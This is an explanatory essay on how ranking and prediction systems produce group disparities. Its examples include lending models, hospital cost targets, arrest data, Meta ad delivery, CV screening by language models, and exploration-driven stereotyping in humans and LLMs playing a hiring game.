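District now has a 12-point weight, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. When a model lacks an input that matters, correlated inputs take on part of the missing input's effect. Here the missing input is worth 20 points, and the share of residents who belong to A differs by 0.6 between the districts, so district gets a weight of 20 × 0.6 = 12. The weight is biased as an estimate of district's own effect, which is zero. The predictions of 86% and 74% are still correct for someone who knows only where a borrower lives.

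The mean score is 83.6 for A and 76.4 for B, so hiding group membership only narrows the gap from 20 points to 7.2. It also puts some people in the wrong order. A member of A in district 2 scores 74 and ranks below a member of B in district 1, who scores 86, although members of A repay more often.

If the lender has money for half the applicants, it will lend to everyone in district 1. That is 80% of A and 20% of B, a selection ratio of 0.25. If the model had been given each person's group, the lender would have funded all of A and none of B. Hiding group from the model helps B in this example, but the result is still very unequal.

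The gap returns if the lender adds more inputs that work as district does. Suppose each one has two values, splits the groups 80 to 20, has no effect on repayment, and is unrelated to the other inputs within each group. The table is based on a model that makes the best possible use of them.

| Inputs like district | Correct guesses of group | Gap in mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 7.2 points |
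| 2 | 80% | 10.6 points |
| 5 | 94% | 16.2 points |
| 10 | 98% | 19.0 points |

The second input widens the gap in scores, because the model gives its guess a higher probability when the two inputs agree. It doesn't make the guess more accurate, since it can only confirm or contradict the first. With ten inputs, the blind model reproduces nearly the whole 20-point difference.

### A real lender's blind model

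If redundant encoding were complete, adding race and sex to a blind model would not change its predictions. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, had an unusual chance to test this because an American online lending platform gave them all the inputs to its risk model. The platform approved and priced loans automatically, without using race or sex. The audit used estimates of race based on surname and place of residence, and estimates of sex based on first name.

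Among 79,251 loans from 2019, those to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. A lender that prices risk accurately should earn about the same from each group, so these differences suggested that the platform's model misjudged risk. The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs, which excluded race and sex. This model underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women. Adding race and sex corrected both errors.

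The two-district lender makes the same kind of error. Its model gives B an average score of 76.4 although only 70% repay, and gives A an average of 83.6 although 90% repay. On the real platform, leaving out race seems to have given Black borrowers cheaper loans than accurate pricing would have. Leaving out sex made loans more expensive for women, so hiding an attribute can hurt the group it was supposed to protect.

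### Anonymised CVs

Employers who want blind hiring often delete names from CVs. Most earlier tests of language models in hiring varied the name or another explicit sign of group, but Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested the hints of ethnicity and sex that can remain without a name. They collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore and had a language model write one nameless CV for each. They then added lines about languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that hinted at one of four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and one sex.

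A CV meant to suggest a Chinese man might list English and Mandarin, the robotics club, volunteer electronics repairs and building PCs. One meant to suggest a Malay woman might list English and Malay, Malay dance, teaching traditional dance to children and performing at weddings. Each of the eight groups had five versions, which made 4,000 marked CVs. All the CVs for any one job had the same qualifications and work history.

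The researchers tested 18 models released in 2025 by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. The models ranged from small open ones such as Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Tan and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well three of the models, Grok 4 Fast and two versions of Gemini Flash, could identify ethnicity and sex. The score counts both wrong and missed identifications and equals 1 when there are none. Scores ran from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for sex. The prompt asked for a best guess based on stereotypes, so these results show that the clues were present, but not that a model infers ethnicity when only told to rank CVs.

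Guessing ethnicity depended almost entirely on the languages line. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 with only that line left in, and 0.13 once it was removed too. Guessing sex depended on several weak clues combined. The same model scored 0.47 from languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering as well, and 0.98 with all four lines.

The clues also changed the rankings. In one test, each model compared every marked CV with an unmarked one for the same job. The gap in win rates between the most and least successful groups averaged 6.5 percentage points. In another, the models scored each CV from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. The gap averaged 6.3 points. CVs suggesting Chinese men did best overall, with an average rank of 1.32 out of 8 in the paired test and 2.25 in the scoring test. CVs suggesting Indian candidates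 came last in the paired test, and those suggesting Malay women came last in the scoring test. Asking a model to explain its decision before giving it didn't reliably narrow the gaps.

A robotics club might be relevant to some jobs, so Tan and colleagues repeated the paired test on four models with only the languages added. The Chinese-marked version won most often in all four, and the gap between the best and worst languages ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 points. None of the job descriptions required a particular language, but about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so a model could have counted Mandarin as a useful skill without treating it as a sign of ethnicity. The experiment shows that details which survive anonymisation can move a CV up or down, but it does not show why. The researchers also deliberately filled each CV with stereotypes, so the gaps are not estimates of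 discrimination in real hiring.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

People often cite an abandoned Amazon project as proof that hiding sex doesn't work. The original account is a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which draws on accounts from five people familiar with the project.

According to these sources, Amazon began building the tool in 2014. A team in Edinburgh created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them on CVs sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. The tool gave candidates one to five stars, and by 2015 Amazon had realised that it was not treating men and women alike for technical jobs. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more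 common on male engineers' CVs. Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but this did not guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017.

Later accounts often simplify the story. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* attributes the decision to the company's inability to ensure that the tool would not learn to discriminate in other ways. Dastin also reports a more basic failure, that the tool often recommended unqualified people and gave results "almost at random". The phrase "stopped using" is disputable because Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it didn't deny that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied solely on the rankings.

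Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, links the bias to the make-up of Amazon's existing workforce, but Dastin describes CVs from applicants, who may or may not have been hired. Dastin also does not say what outcome the models learned to predict, or whether sex was among their inputs. The Amazon story is good evidence that a model can pick up words linked to sex, but much weaker evidence about the effect of hiding sex, because nobody has reported that Amazon hid it.

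### When hiding an attribute helps

An input can reveal a group and still have no effect on a ranking. If A and B had both repaid 80% of the time, district would identify a borrower's group just as accurately, but the model would give it no weight. The model would also give district no weight if other inputs, such as income and job losses, fully explained why B repaid less often.

In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues examined how much of machine learning's advantage in mortgage lending comes from inferring race. In a VoxEU column on an earlier version, they compare a standard statistical model with a more flexible one on about 10 million American mortgages. Neither model used race as an input. The flexible model gave lower risk estimates than the standard one for about 65% of white and Asian borrowers, but for only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

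Most of the improvement in accuracy came from finding more complicated patterns in permitted inputs such as income and credit score, rather than from reconstructing race. When Fuster and colleagues added race to the standard model, accuracy improved by less than a tenth as much as when they added both race and flexibility. A lender with access to browsing histories might get a different result.

A small gain in accuracy can come with a large change in who is selected. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) used New York census data to predict who earns at least $50,000. With education and sex as inputs, a standard model put 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women in the high-earning class. Men needed a two-year college degree to be placed in that class, while women needed a master's. Removing sex from the inputs lowered accuracy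 from 70.0% to 69.9%. The same education threshold then applied to everyone, and the model put 38.9% of men and 44.9% of women in the high-earning class, since more of the women were highly educated.

The change is large because such models deduct the same amount from every woman's score before converting it into a probability, and this shifts probabilities most in the middle of the scale. A deduction that lowers a probability of 95% to 90% would lower one of 68% to 50%, which is the cut-off.

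In two American census datasets and one of Swiss job seekers, Höltgen and Oliver found that leaving out the protected attribute shrank gaps in selection rates by roughly 15% to 80%, with less than a 1% loss of accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Classification* that a model without the attribute will be essentially equivalent to one with it. The number of inputs may explain the difference, since *Classification* makes its claim about very large sets of inputs and the models without the attribute in these tests had between 9 and 28.

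Austria's employment service planned a system that would have offered costly training only to job seekers with middling prospects. Its published formula included a deduction for being a woman and another for care obligations, which applied only to women. Removing only sex from the formula would have left the care deduction in place. The system put 5% of women and 3% of men in the group whose prospects were too poor for training.

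Höltgen and Oliver approximated the system with the Swiss data, which had no such care input. The more flexible of their two models ruled 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men out of training when it included sex. When they left sex out, the shares changed to 6.1% of women and 4.5% of men, and the model predicted almost as well. The remaining gap of 1.6 points came through the other inputs.

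## How does the choice of what to optimise carry stereotypes into a ranking?

Group differences can also enter a ranking system through the target it predicts, and leaving race and sex out of the inputs doesn't prevent that. The lenders in the previous section had good records of the outcome they cared about, because a bank knows who repaid. Many organisations lack such records, so they predict something close to that outcome that they do record. A hospital that wants to know how much care its patients need has records of what their care cost. A judge who wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime has records of arrests. An employer looking for able staff has a list of the people earlier managers chose. Search engines and social networks try to show people relevant things, and they measure relevance by counting clicks.

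Machine learning researchers call the recorded outcome a label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses "label bias" to mean systematic differences between the recorded outcome and the true one. Random errors are less of a problem, because if cost were need plus unrelated noise, information that improved predictions of cost would generally improve predictions of need too. The ranking goes wrong when the recorded outcome is consistently too high or too low for one group.

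Suppose patients in group A cost $2,000 a year for each chronic illness they have, and patients in group B cost $1,600 because they have more trouble getting appointments. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives the same score, $8,000, to a member of A with four illnesses and a member of B with five. If a clinic gives extra help to everyone who scores at least $8,000, members of B have to be sicker to get it. A more accurate model of cost wouldn't fix this, and neither would adding group membership to the model's inputs, because the predictions are already right.

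### Health costs and health needs

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a very similar case in American hospitals, which used a commercial system to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are limited because the programmes are expensive. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year.

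Outside researchers rarely see a commercial system's inputs, target and results together. Obermeyer and colleagues had all of them for one large academic hospital, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The system took in a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. It predicted the total cost of each patient's care in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolment.

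At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. A count of illnesses depends on diagnosis, so it could miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor. But blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that, among patients with equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

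The system nevertheless predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the scores only with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

The problem arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Less of the money spent on them went to surgery and specialists, and more to emergency visits and dialysis. All of these patients had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to travel to appointments or take time off, and that distrust and doctors' attitudes also play a part. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more preventive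 care than those assigned to white doctors. Their own data measure the gap in spending well, but not how much each cause contributes to it.

### What a different target changes

To estimate how many places were at stake, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no system could know in advance. The result is therefore better read as a measure of how large the gap was than as what a fair system would do, although people often quote it as the latter.

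In a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way but on different targets, all without using race. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black share of this group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
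| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the ranking's target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The selected patients also accounted for about a quarter less of the hospital's costs, so a hospital that only wanted to find its most expensive patients would have a reason to keep ranking by cost. Studies weaken that reason by showing that these programmes don't reduce costs overall. The programmes mainly prevent the sudden crises that put people in hospital.

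Illness is also an imperfect target. The hospital would ideally choose the patients whom the programme would help most, and it assumes that these are the sickest, but some very sick patients may gain little from an extra nurse. Illness is still closer to the programme's purpose than past access to care is.

Doctors could have corrected the scores, since they made the final decision on most patients, but their review corrected very little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illnesses within each band would have given 26.9%.

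The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data of about 3.7 million patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training method but changed the target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

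New York's financial and health regulators also wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the system. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the regulators called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", and told the company to stop using the system or produce evidence against the study. UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost", and that hospitals should combine its scores with a doctor's knowledge of the patient. The model does predict cost well, but using cost as the target is the problem. The enrolment figures also make it hard to rely on doctors to correct the scores, at least at the hospital in the study.

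Hospitals may be able to catch this kind of mistake before they build a ranking system. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method called AEquity on the same problem, using a sample of 1,024 patients, half Black and half white. This sample was 3% of the available data, but it was enough to identify which of the three targets in the table was least biased. The method still works only if someone has already recorded a better target to compare with.

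### Arrests and crimes

Nobody has that better record for crime. The police never learn of many offences, and whether an offender is arrested depends partly on where the police are. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle which found that concentrating police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did.

This can badly mislead a model. Suppose, for example, that in each of two districts, half the residents commit an offence every year and the other half never do. Police arrest 80% of each year's offenders in the first district, where they patrol heavily, and 20% in the second. Now compare two people, one from each district, neither of whom was arrested last year.

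- In the heavily policed district, out of every 100 residents, 10 are offenders who escaped arrest and 50 are innocent. The chance that someone with a clean record is an offender is 10 in 60, or 17%. The chance of an arrest next year is 80% of that, or 13%.
- In the lightly policed district, 40 are offenders who escaped arrest and 50 are innocent. The chance that someone with a clean record is an offender is 40 in 90, or 44%. The chance of an arrest next year is 20% of that, or 9%.

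A model that predicts arrests perfectly can rank a person from a heavily policed district as a greater risk than someone from another district who is much more likely to commit a crime. If most members of one group live in the heavily policed district, the ranking will overstate the risk that the group's law-abiding members pose. Removing district from the model would make it worse at predicting arrests but could make it better at predicting crime.

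Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Call the true outcome *Y*, the recorded outcome *Y′*, the inputs already in the model *X*, and the doubtful extra input *Z*. Suppose that among people with the same *X*, a higher *Z* goes with a higher *Y′* on average but with a lower *Y*, or the reverse. Then, as long as the fuller model's prediction is linear in *Z*,

E[(Ŷ<sub>X</sub> − Y)²] < E[(Ŷ<sub>X,Z</sub> − Y)²],

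where Ŷ<sub>X</sub> is the best prediction of *Y′* from *X* alone and Ŷ<sub>X,Z</sub> is the best prediction of *Y′* from both. In words, leaving *Z* out gives a smaller average squared error on the outcome that matters. This contradicts the usual advice to give a model every input available and let it ignore the useless ones.

An analyst can use arrest data to calculate how *Z* relates to arrests, but has to guess how it relates to crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county and simulated their later offending under a range of assumptions. The model without location predicted crime better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, but the model with location did better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

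Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could check their argument more directly on the hospital case, where both costs and illnesses are on record. They trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital's data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. One model had 150 inputs, including race, sex, age and past spending, while the other had only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients, and more Black patients, at every programme size they tried.

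This is consistent with the audit of the online lender, even though Coots and colleagues corrected errors there by adding race and sex. That lender was predicting how loans performed, which is close to what it cared about. Race and past spending help a model predict cost more accurately, but when cost understates the needs of Black patients, more accurate predictions of cost understate them too.

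### Ability and past hiring

An employer that trains a model on its recruiters' past choices has a similar problem. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a later chapter of the textbook that contains *Classification*, describes an experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with pairs of fictitious CVs that were identical except for the name. CVs with white-sounding names such as Emily and Greg got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha and Jamal, a difference equivalent to eight extra years of experience.

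If recruiters called back applicants named Emily more often than applicants named Lakisha, a model trained to predict those callbacks can be accurate only by scoring the Lakishas lower. Hiding the names may not remove all of the difference in scores. The model's score predicts what recruiters did, even if people describe it as a prediction of ability.

The call-centre retailer avoids copying its recruiters' judgments by predicting who will stay for a year. But if some managers treat women badly and the women leave, the formula links leaving to the women's characteristics rather than to how they were treated. Something like work quality would be a better target, but supervisors' ratings can reflect the same prejudices, and a typing test covers only a small part of the job.

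### Image search results

The right answer is less obvious when a system ranks content. If someone searches for pictures of a chief executive and most of the results show men, the results might match the real proportion, since most chief executives are men, or they might exaggerate it. The ranking might also follow users' clicks, if people prefer pictures that fit their expectations. Labour statistics can help show whether the results exaggerate, but to test whether clicks are responsible, a researcher needs evidence about what affects the ranking.

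The classic comparison dates from 2013, when Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson took the top 100 Google image results for each of 45 occupations and compared the share of women with US employment figures. The two were within five percentage points for nearly half the occupations. But women made up only 11% of the people in the results for "CEO", compared with 27% of US chief executives, and 64% of those in the results for telemarketers, compared with about 50% in the actual job. Overall, the results slightly exaggerated the stereotype for each job and slightly under-represented women. The data are too old to show what Google returns today.

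Google searches images from all over the world, so American employment figures may not be the right benchmark for its results. If most executives pictured in photo libraries are men, a search engine could represent the web accurately and still exaggerate how many real executives are men.

Ranking by clicks could also exaggerate stereotypes. In a study by Kay and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to sets of search results that fitted the stereotype, so a search engine that maximises satisfaction might rank stereotypical pictures higher. As with the recruiter's list of six candidates, a tiny difference could be enough. If pictures of men had a predicted click rate of 5.1% and otherwise identical pictures of women had 5.0%, every man would rank above every woman. The ratings make this explanation plausible, but they don't show that Google's ranking worked this way.

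Skewed results can change what people believe. In another of Kay and colleagues' experiments, people estimated the share of women in an occupation, saw search results with an altered mix of men and women, then estimated again later. Those results accounted for about 7% of the later estimate, and people's earlier opinion mattered much more. In 2022 Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio showed people image results for unfamiliar occupations, with a mix of men and women based on search results from countries with more or less gender inequality. The mix affected whom people pictured in the job and whom they chose to hire. People probably have few prior beliefs about an occupation they've never heard of, so the effect on a manager hiring for a familiar job could be much smaller.

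### How an advertisement finds its audience

Advertising gives better evidence about mechanisms, because researchers can buy advertisements and vary them. Each time a space opens on someone's screen, the platform ranks the ads that could fill it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, the owner of Facebook, uses:

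Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is the probability that a particular user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an employer bids $1 per click for a job ad open to everyone, and the platform estimates that men will click 1.6% of the time and women 1.4%. Ignoring quality, the ad is worth 1.6 cents for a man and 1.4 cents for a woman. If the best rival ad is always worth 1.5 cents, the platform shows the job ad to every man and no women. In practice, the value of the best rival ad varies between auctions, so the actual split would be less extreme.

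Platforms have a sensible reason to use such estimates, which according to *Into the Unknown* (2026) are meant to spare users irrelevant and spammy ads and get advertisers more responses for their money. But a click is a poor measure of what a job ad is worth to someone, because a woman who isn't shown an ad for a job she would have taken misses out on the job itself.

In 2013, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported the results of searching for 2,184 full names on Google and on the Reuters website, which carried Google's ads. First names given mostly to Black babies were more likely to bring up ads suggesting that the person had an arrest record, and 25% more likely on the Reuters site. These ads appeared whether or not the company that placed them held an arrest record under that name.

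The company told Sweeney that it had supplied the same ad wording for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. Google's system tended to show the version of an ad that got more clicks. If people who searched for Black-sounding names clicked slightly more often on ads containing the word "arrest", the system would have learned to show those ads with such names. Sweeney couldn't see the click data, so her searches established the pattern but not its cause.

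### Facebook's job and housing advertisements

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, learned more by placing the ads themselves. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads that got millions of views. They gave the ads they were comparing the same target audience, so the advertiser's choice of audience couldn't explain any difference in who saw them.

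Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. Among housing ads with the same targeting and budget, some reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others reached one that was about 51% Black. These are the most extreme results from a small set of ads, and the researchers don't claim that they represent job and housing ads in general.

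Ali and colleagues tested whether men's clicks on the lumber ads explained the skew in who was shown them. They made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so that a person saw a blank white square but the software could still read the image data. Facebook delivered these ads differently depending on the hidden image. Users couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so the skew must have come from the platform's automated prediction of who would be interested.

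This rules out clicks on these ads as the cause, but earlier clicks may still have contributed, because the platform presumably learned to make its predictions from how people had responded to earlier ads. It also doesn't show whether the predictions matched or exaggerated real differences in interest. To test that, a researcher would have to show the same ad to random samples of men and women and compare their responses with the platform's estimates. Facebook could easily run that test, but an outsider can't make the system show an ad at random.

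Price can also skew an ad's audience. Ali and colleagues ran identical ads with different budgets, and the audience went from over 55% men at very low budgets to under 45% men at high ones. *Into the Unknown* describes a similar finding by the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, who studied a gender-neutral ad for careers in science and technology. More men than women saw it because other advertisers competed harder for women's attention, which made women more expensive to reach. An employer with a small budget can therefore end up advertising mostly to men, even if women are just as interested in the job and no stereotype about the job is involved.

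### Advertising after the settlement

In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discriminatory housing ads and agreed to change how it delivers them. Its Variance Reduction System compares the mix of people who see an ad with the mix of people who could have seen it, and raises or lowers bids to bring the two closer. Variance is the share of views that would have to move between groups for the two mixes to match. If men are 50% of the people who could have seen an ad but get 40% of its views, the variance is 10%. For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the settlement requires a variance of 10% or less by sex for 91.7% of ads and by estimated race for 81% of ads.

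Imana and colleagues made the first fully independent test of the system. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads and declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on. The ads were for things such as hair products, golf, university courses and insurance, because an undeclared housing ad would have broken Meta's rules. Without the system, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Differences by sex were already under 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without the system.

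The researchers had no access to Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that had the system switched on. Their test therefore shows that the system gives very different ads audiences with a similar racial mix, but it doesn't show whether that mix is right.

Meta also says it applies the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement doesn't cover. Imana and colleagues tested this with a hair product ad whose audience was usually 60% to 65% Black. When they declared it as a housing ad, the share fell to 43% or 44%. When they declared it as an employment or credit ad, the share stayed at 55% to 60%, and the variance remained above the limit for housing ads. The test used one ad with three audiences, but it suggests Meta's correction was much weaker for jobs than for housing.

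Making an ad's audience more even can also make it smaller. Across the 36 pairs, switching the system on reduced the average number of people reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of six comparisons involving the hair product ad, fewer people in each group saw it. The settlement permits this. It also measures variance using views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would have zero variance against an equal baseline.

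The rules also let Meta exempt its largest campaigns. Under the settlement, 19% of the larger housing ads can exceed the 10% limit for race, and Meta can choose which. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using public data on political ads, where the largest 19% of ads received 79% of all views. They don't claim that Meta actually chooses the largest ads to exempt.

Skewed delivery is still a problem outside housing. *Into the Unknown* examined a real campaign that promoted resources for small business owners, and presented an intervention to reduce the skew in who saw the ads. Imana and colleagues also tried reducing skew by splitting an ad's budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system for reducing skew did, and cost the advertiser less.

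## Can optimisation create a group hierarchy where the groups do not differ?

The systems described so far started from an existing difference between groups in repayment, hospital bills, arrests or past clicks. But a system that learns from its own decisions can end up treating groups differently even if they are identical. It gets results only for the people it selects, so a wrong estimate about everyone else can go uncorrected.

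### How one failed hire can shut a group out

An employer filling a series of vacancies must choose each time between the kind of person who has done well before and a kind it knows less about. Computer scientists call the first option exploitation and the second exploration. An employer that explores may miss a good hire today, but what it learns can improve later decisions.

Suppose that members of groups A and B both succeed in a job 90% of the time, and that a simple learning program starts without this information. It estimates each group's success rate as (successes + 1) / (hires + 2), which is 1/2 before anyone has been hired. It always hires from the group with the higher estimate, and chooses at random if the estimates are equal.

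Suppose the coin toss selects A and the hire fails. The estimate for A drops to 1/3, so the program hires next from B, whose estimate is still 1/2. If that hire succeeds, B's estimate rises to 2/3, and another success raises it to 3/4. The program can hire from A again only if B's estimate also falls to 1/3. The chance of that is about 10%, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that B's first hire also fails. Otherwise, A's estimate stays at 1/3 permanently, based on a single hire.

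A lucky start for one group can shut out the other. If the first hire from A succeeds, A's estimated success rate rises to 2/3, and there is a more than 90% chance that the program never hires from B.

The program gets evidence about a group only by hiring from it. It can therefore correct an estimate that is too high, but an estimate that is too low stays uncorrected because the program stops hiring from that group. Jerker Denrell and James March, who study organisations, called this the hot-stove effect.

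A more sophisticated program would sometimes give the weaker-looking group another chance. One standard method, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each group, draws a number at random from each range, and picks the group with the highest draw. A group that the program has little data on has a wide range, so it still gets picked sometimes. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) simulated this method with four groups that all succeeded 90% of the time. Over 40 choices, the program still concentrated on one group and underestimated the rest.

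### People in an invented city

Bai then tested whether people do the same. Participants visited a fictional city with four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and picked someone to help with a small business in each of 40 rounds. Each success earned them a cent. Every group helped 90% of the time, but the participants weren't told this.

People who chose their own partners picked their favourite group about 22 times and their least favourite about 5 times. Afterwards they estimated how often members of each group would help, and their average estimates ranged from 86% for the favourite to 42% for the least favourite. Some of that spread is noise, because people who met partners at random also gave different estimates for the four groups, but those ranged only from 93% to 76%.

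A second experiment with 2,005 people found a smaller effect, with estimates running from 84% to 52%. Some participants watched a replay of someone else's choices and results instead of choosing for themselves. Their ratings differed between groups at least as much as those of the people who had chosen, so the lopsided sample seems to matter more than any feeling of having chosen well.

In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske turned the game into one about hiring. Participants filled vacancies in 20 real occupations, which fell into four classes according to whether people associate them with competence (lawyers), warmth (childcare aides), both (doctors) or neither (janitors). Participants carried their impressions from one job to similar ones. Someone who had found that Rekus made good custodians would then hire them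 as cashiers and dishwashers, without having tried a Reku in either job. Different groups ended up in different classes of work, and participants then rated the groups differently for competence and trustworthiness.

The participants were online workers playing for small sums, and Bai and colleagues warn against assuming that real managers would behave the same way. But groups such as the Tufas and Wekis were invented, so no participant belonged to one or had heard anything about them, which rules out the usual explanations.

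### Language models in the same game

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the hiring game to language models. The prompt told each model that it was a consultant to the city's mayor and should make as many successful hires as possible. In each of 40 rounds, they gave the model a vacancy and one candidate from each group, and after it chose one, told it whether the hire had succeeded. All candidates had a 90% chance of success. They ran the game 30 times for each combination of model and prompt, with the jobs in a new order each time.

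To measure the sorting, Wu and colleagues used a stratification index, which shows how far each group's hires are concentrated in particular classes of job. If *p*<sub>g</sub> is the share of group *g*'s hires that went to each of the four classes, the index for one game is

SI = 2 − average over groups of H(*p*<sub>g</sub>), where H(*p*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

H is entropy, a measure of spread. It equals 2 when a group's hires divide evenly among the four classes and 0 when they are all in one class. The index therefore runs from 0, when there is no sorting, to 2, when each group is confined to a single class. Even random hiring scores above 0, because a group gets only about ten hires in a game, and these rarely divide evenly.

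The January 2026 version of the paper gives these averages:

| Who made the hires | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, asked to reason first | 0.89 |
| All frontier models tested | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

If each group had one favoured class and the rest of its hires were spread evenly over the other three, a score of 0.84 would mean that about three-quarters of its hires were in the favoured class, and a score of 1.39 would mean about 90% were. Qwen's result is too close to the human result to distinguish the two, but the other models mostly scored well above the human result.

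Newer and larger models sorted more than older and smaller ones in every family. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly, and Haiku hired about as evenly as chance would. Haiku isn't necessarily fairer, because Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw more precise inferences from past results. A weak model may have spread its hires around because it learned little from those results. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard question-and-answer test for familiar stereotypes, tended to do worse in the hiring game, so a developer who relied on that test could miss this problem.

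Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* names GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the newest models in the study, none of which appears in the January version. It reports the same overall gap, with models scoring 65% above people, and the same trend of newer models sorting more. It also describes a case much like the failed hire from group A, in which a model learned that one hire had not made a good doctor, then avoided that person's whole group for medical jobs and hired its members as janitors instead.

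### Did the models already associate the names with jobs?

Different groups usually ended up in the good jobs in different games. Wu and colleagues measured how much each group's mix of jobs changed between games, on a scale where 0 means no change, and the average was 0.52 for models and 0.47 for people. If the sorting had come from the training data, for example because "Tufa" sounded like a doctor's name, a model should have sorted the groups the same way in every game.

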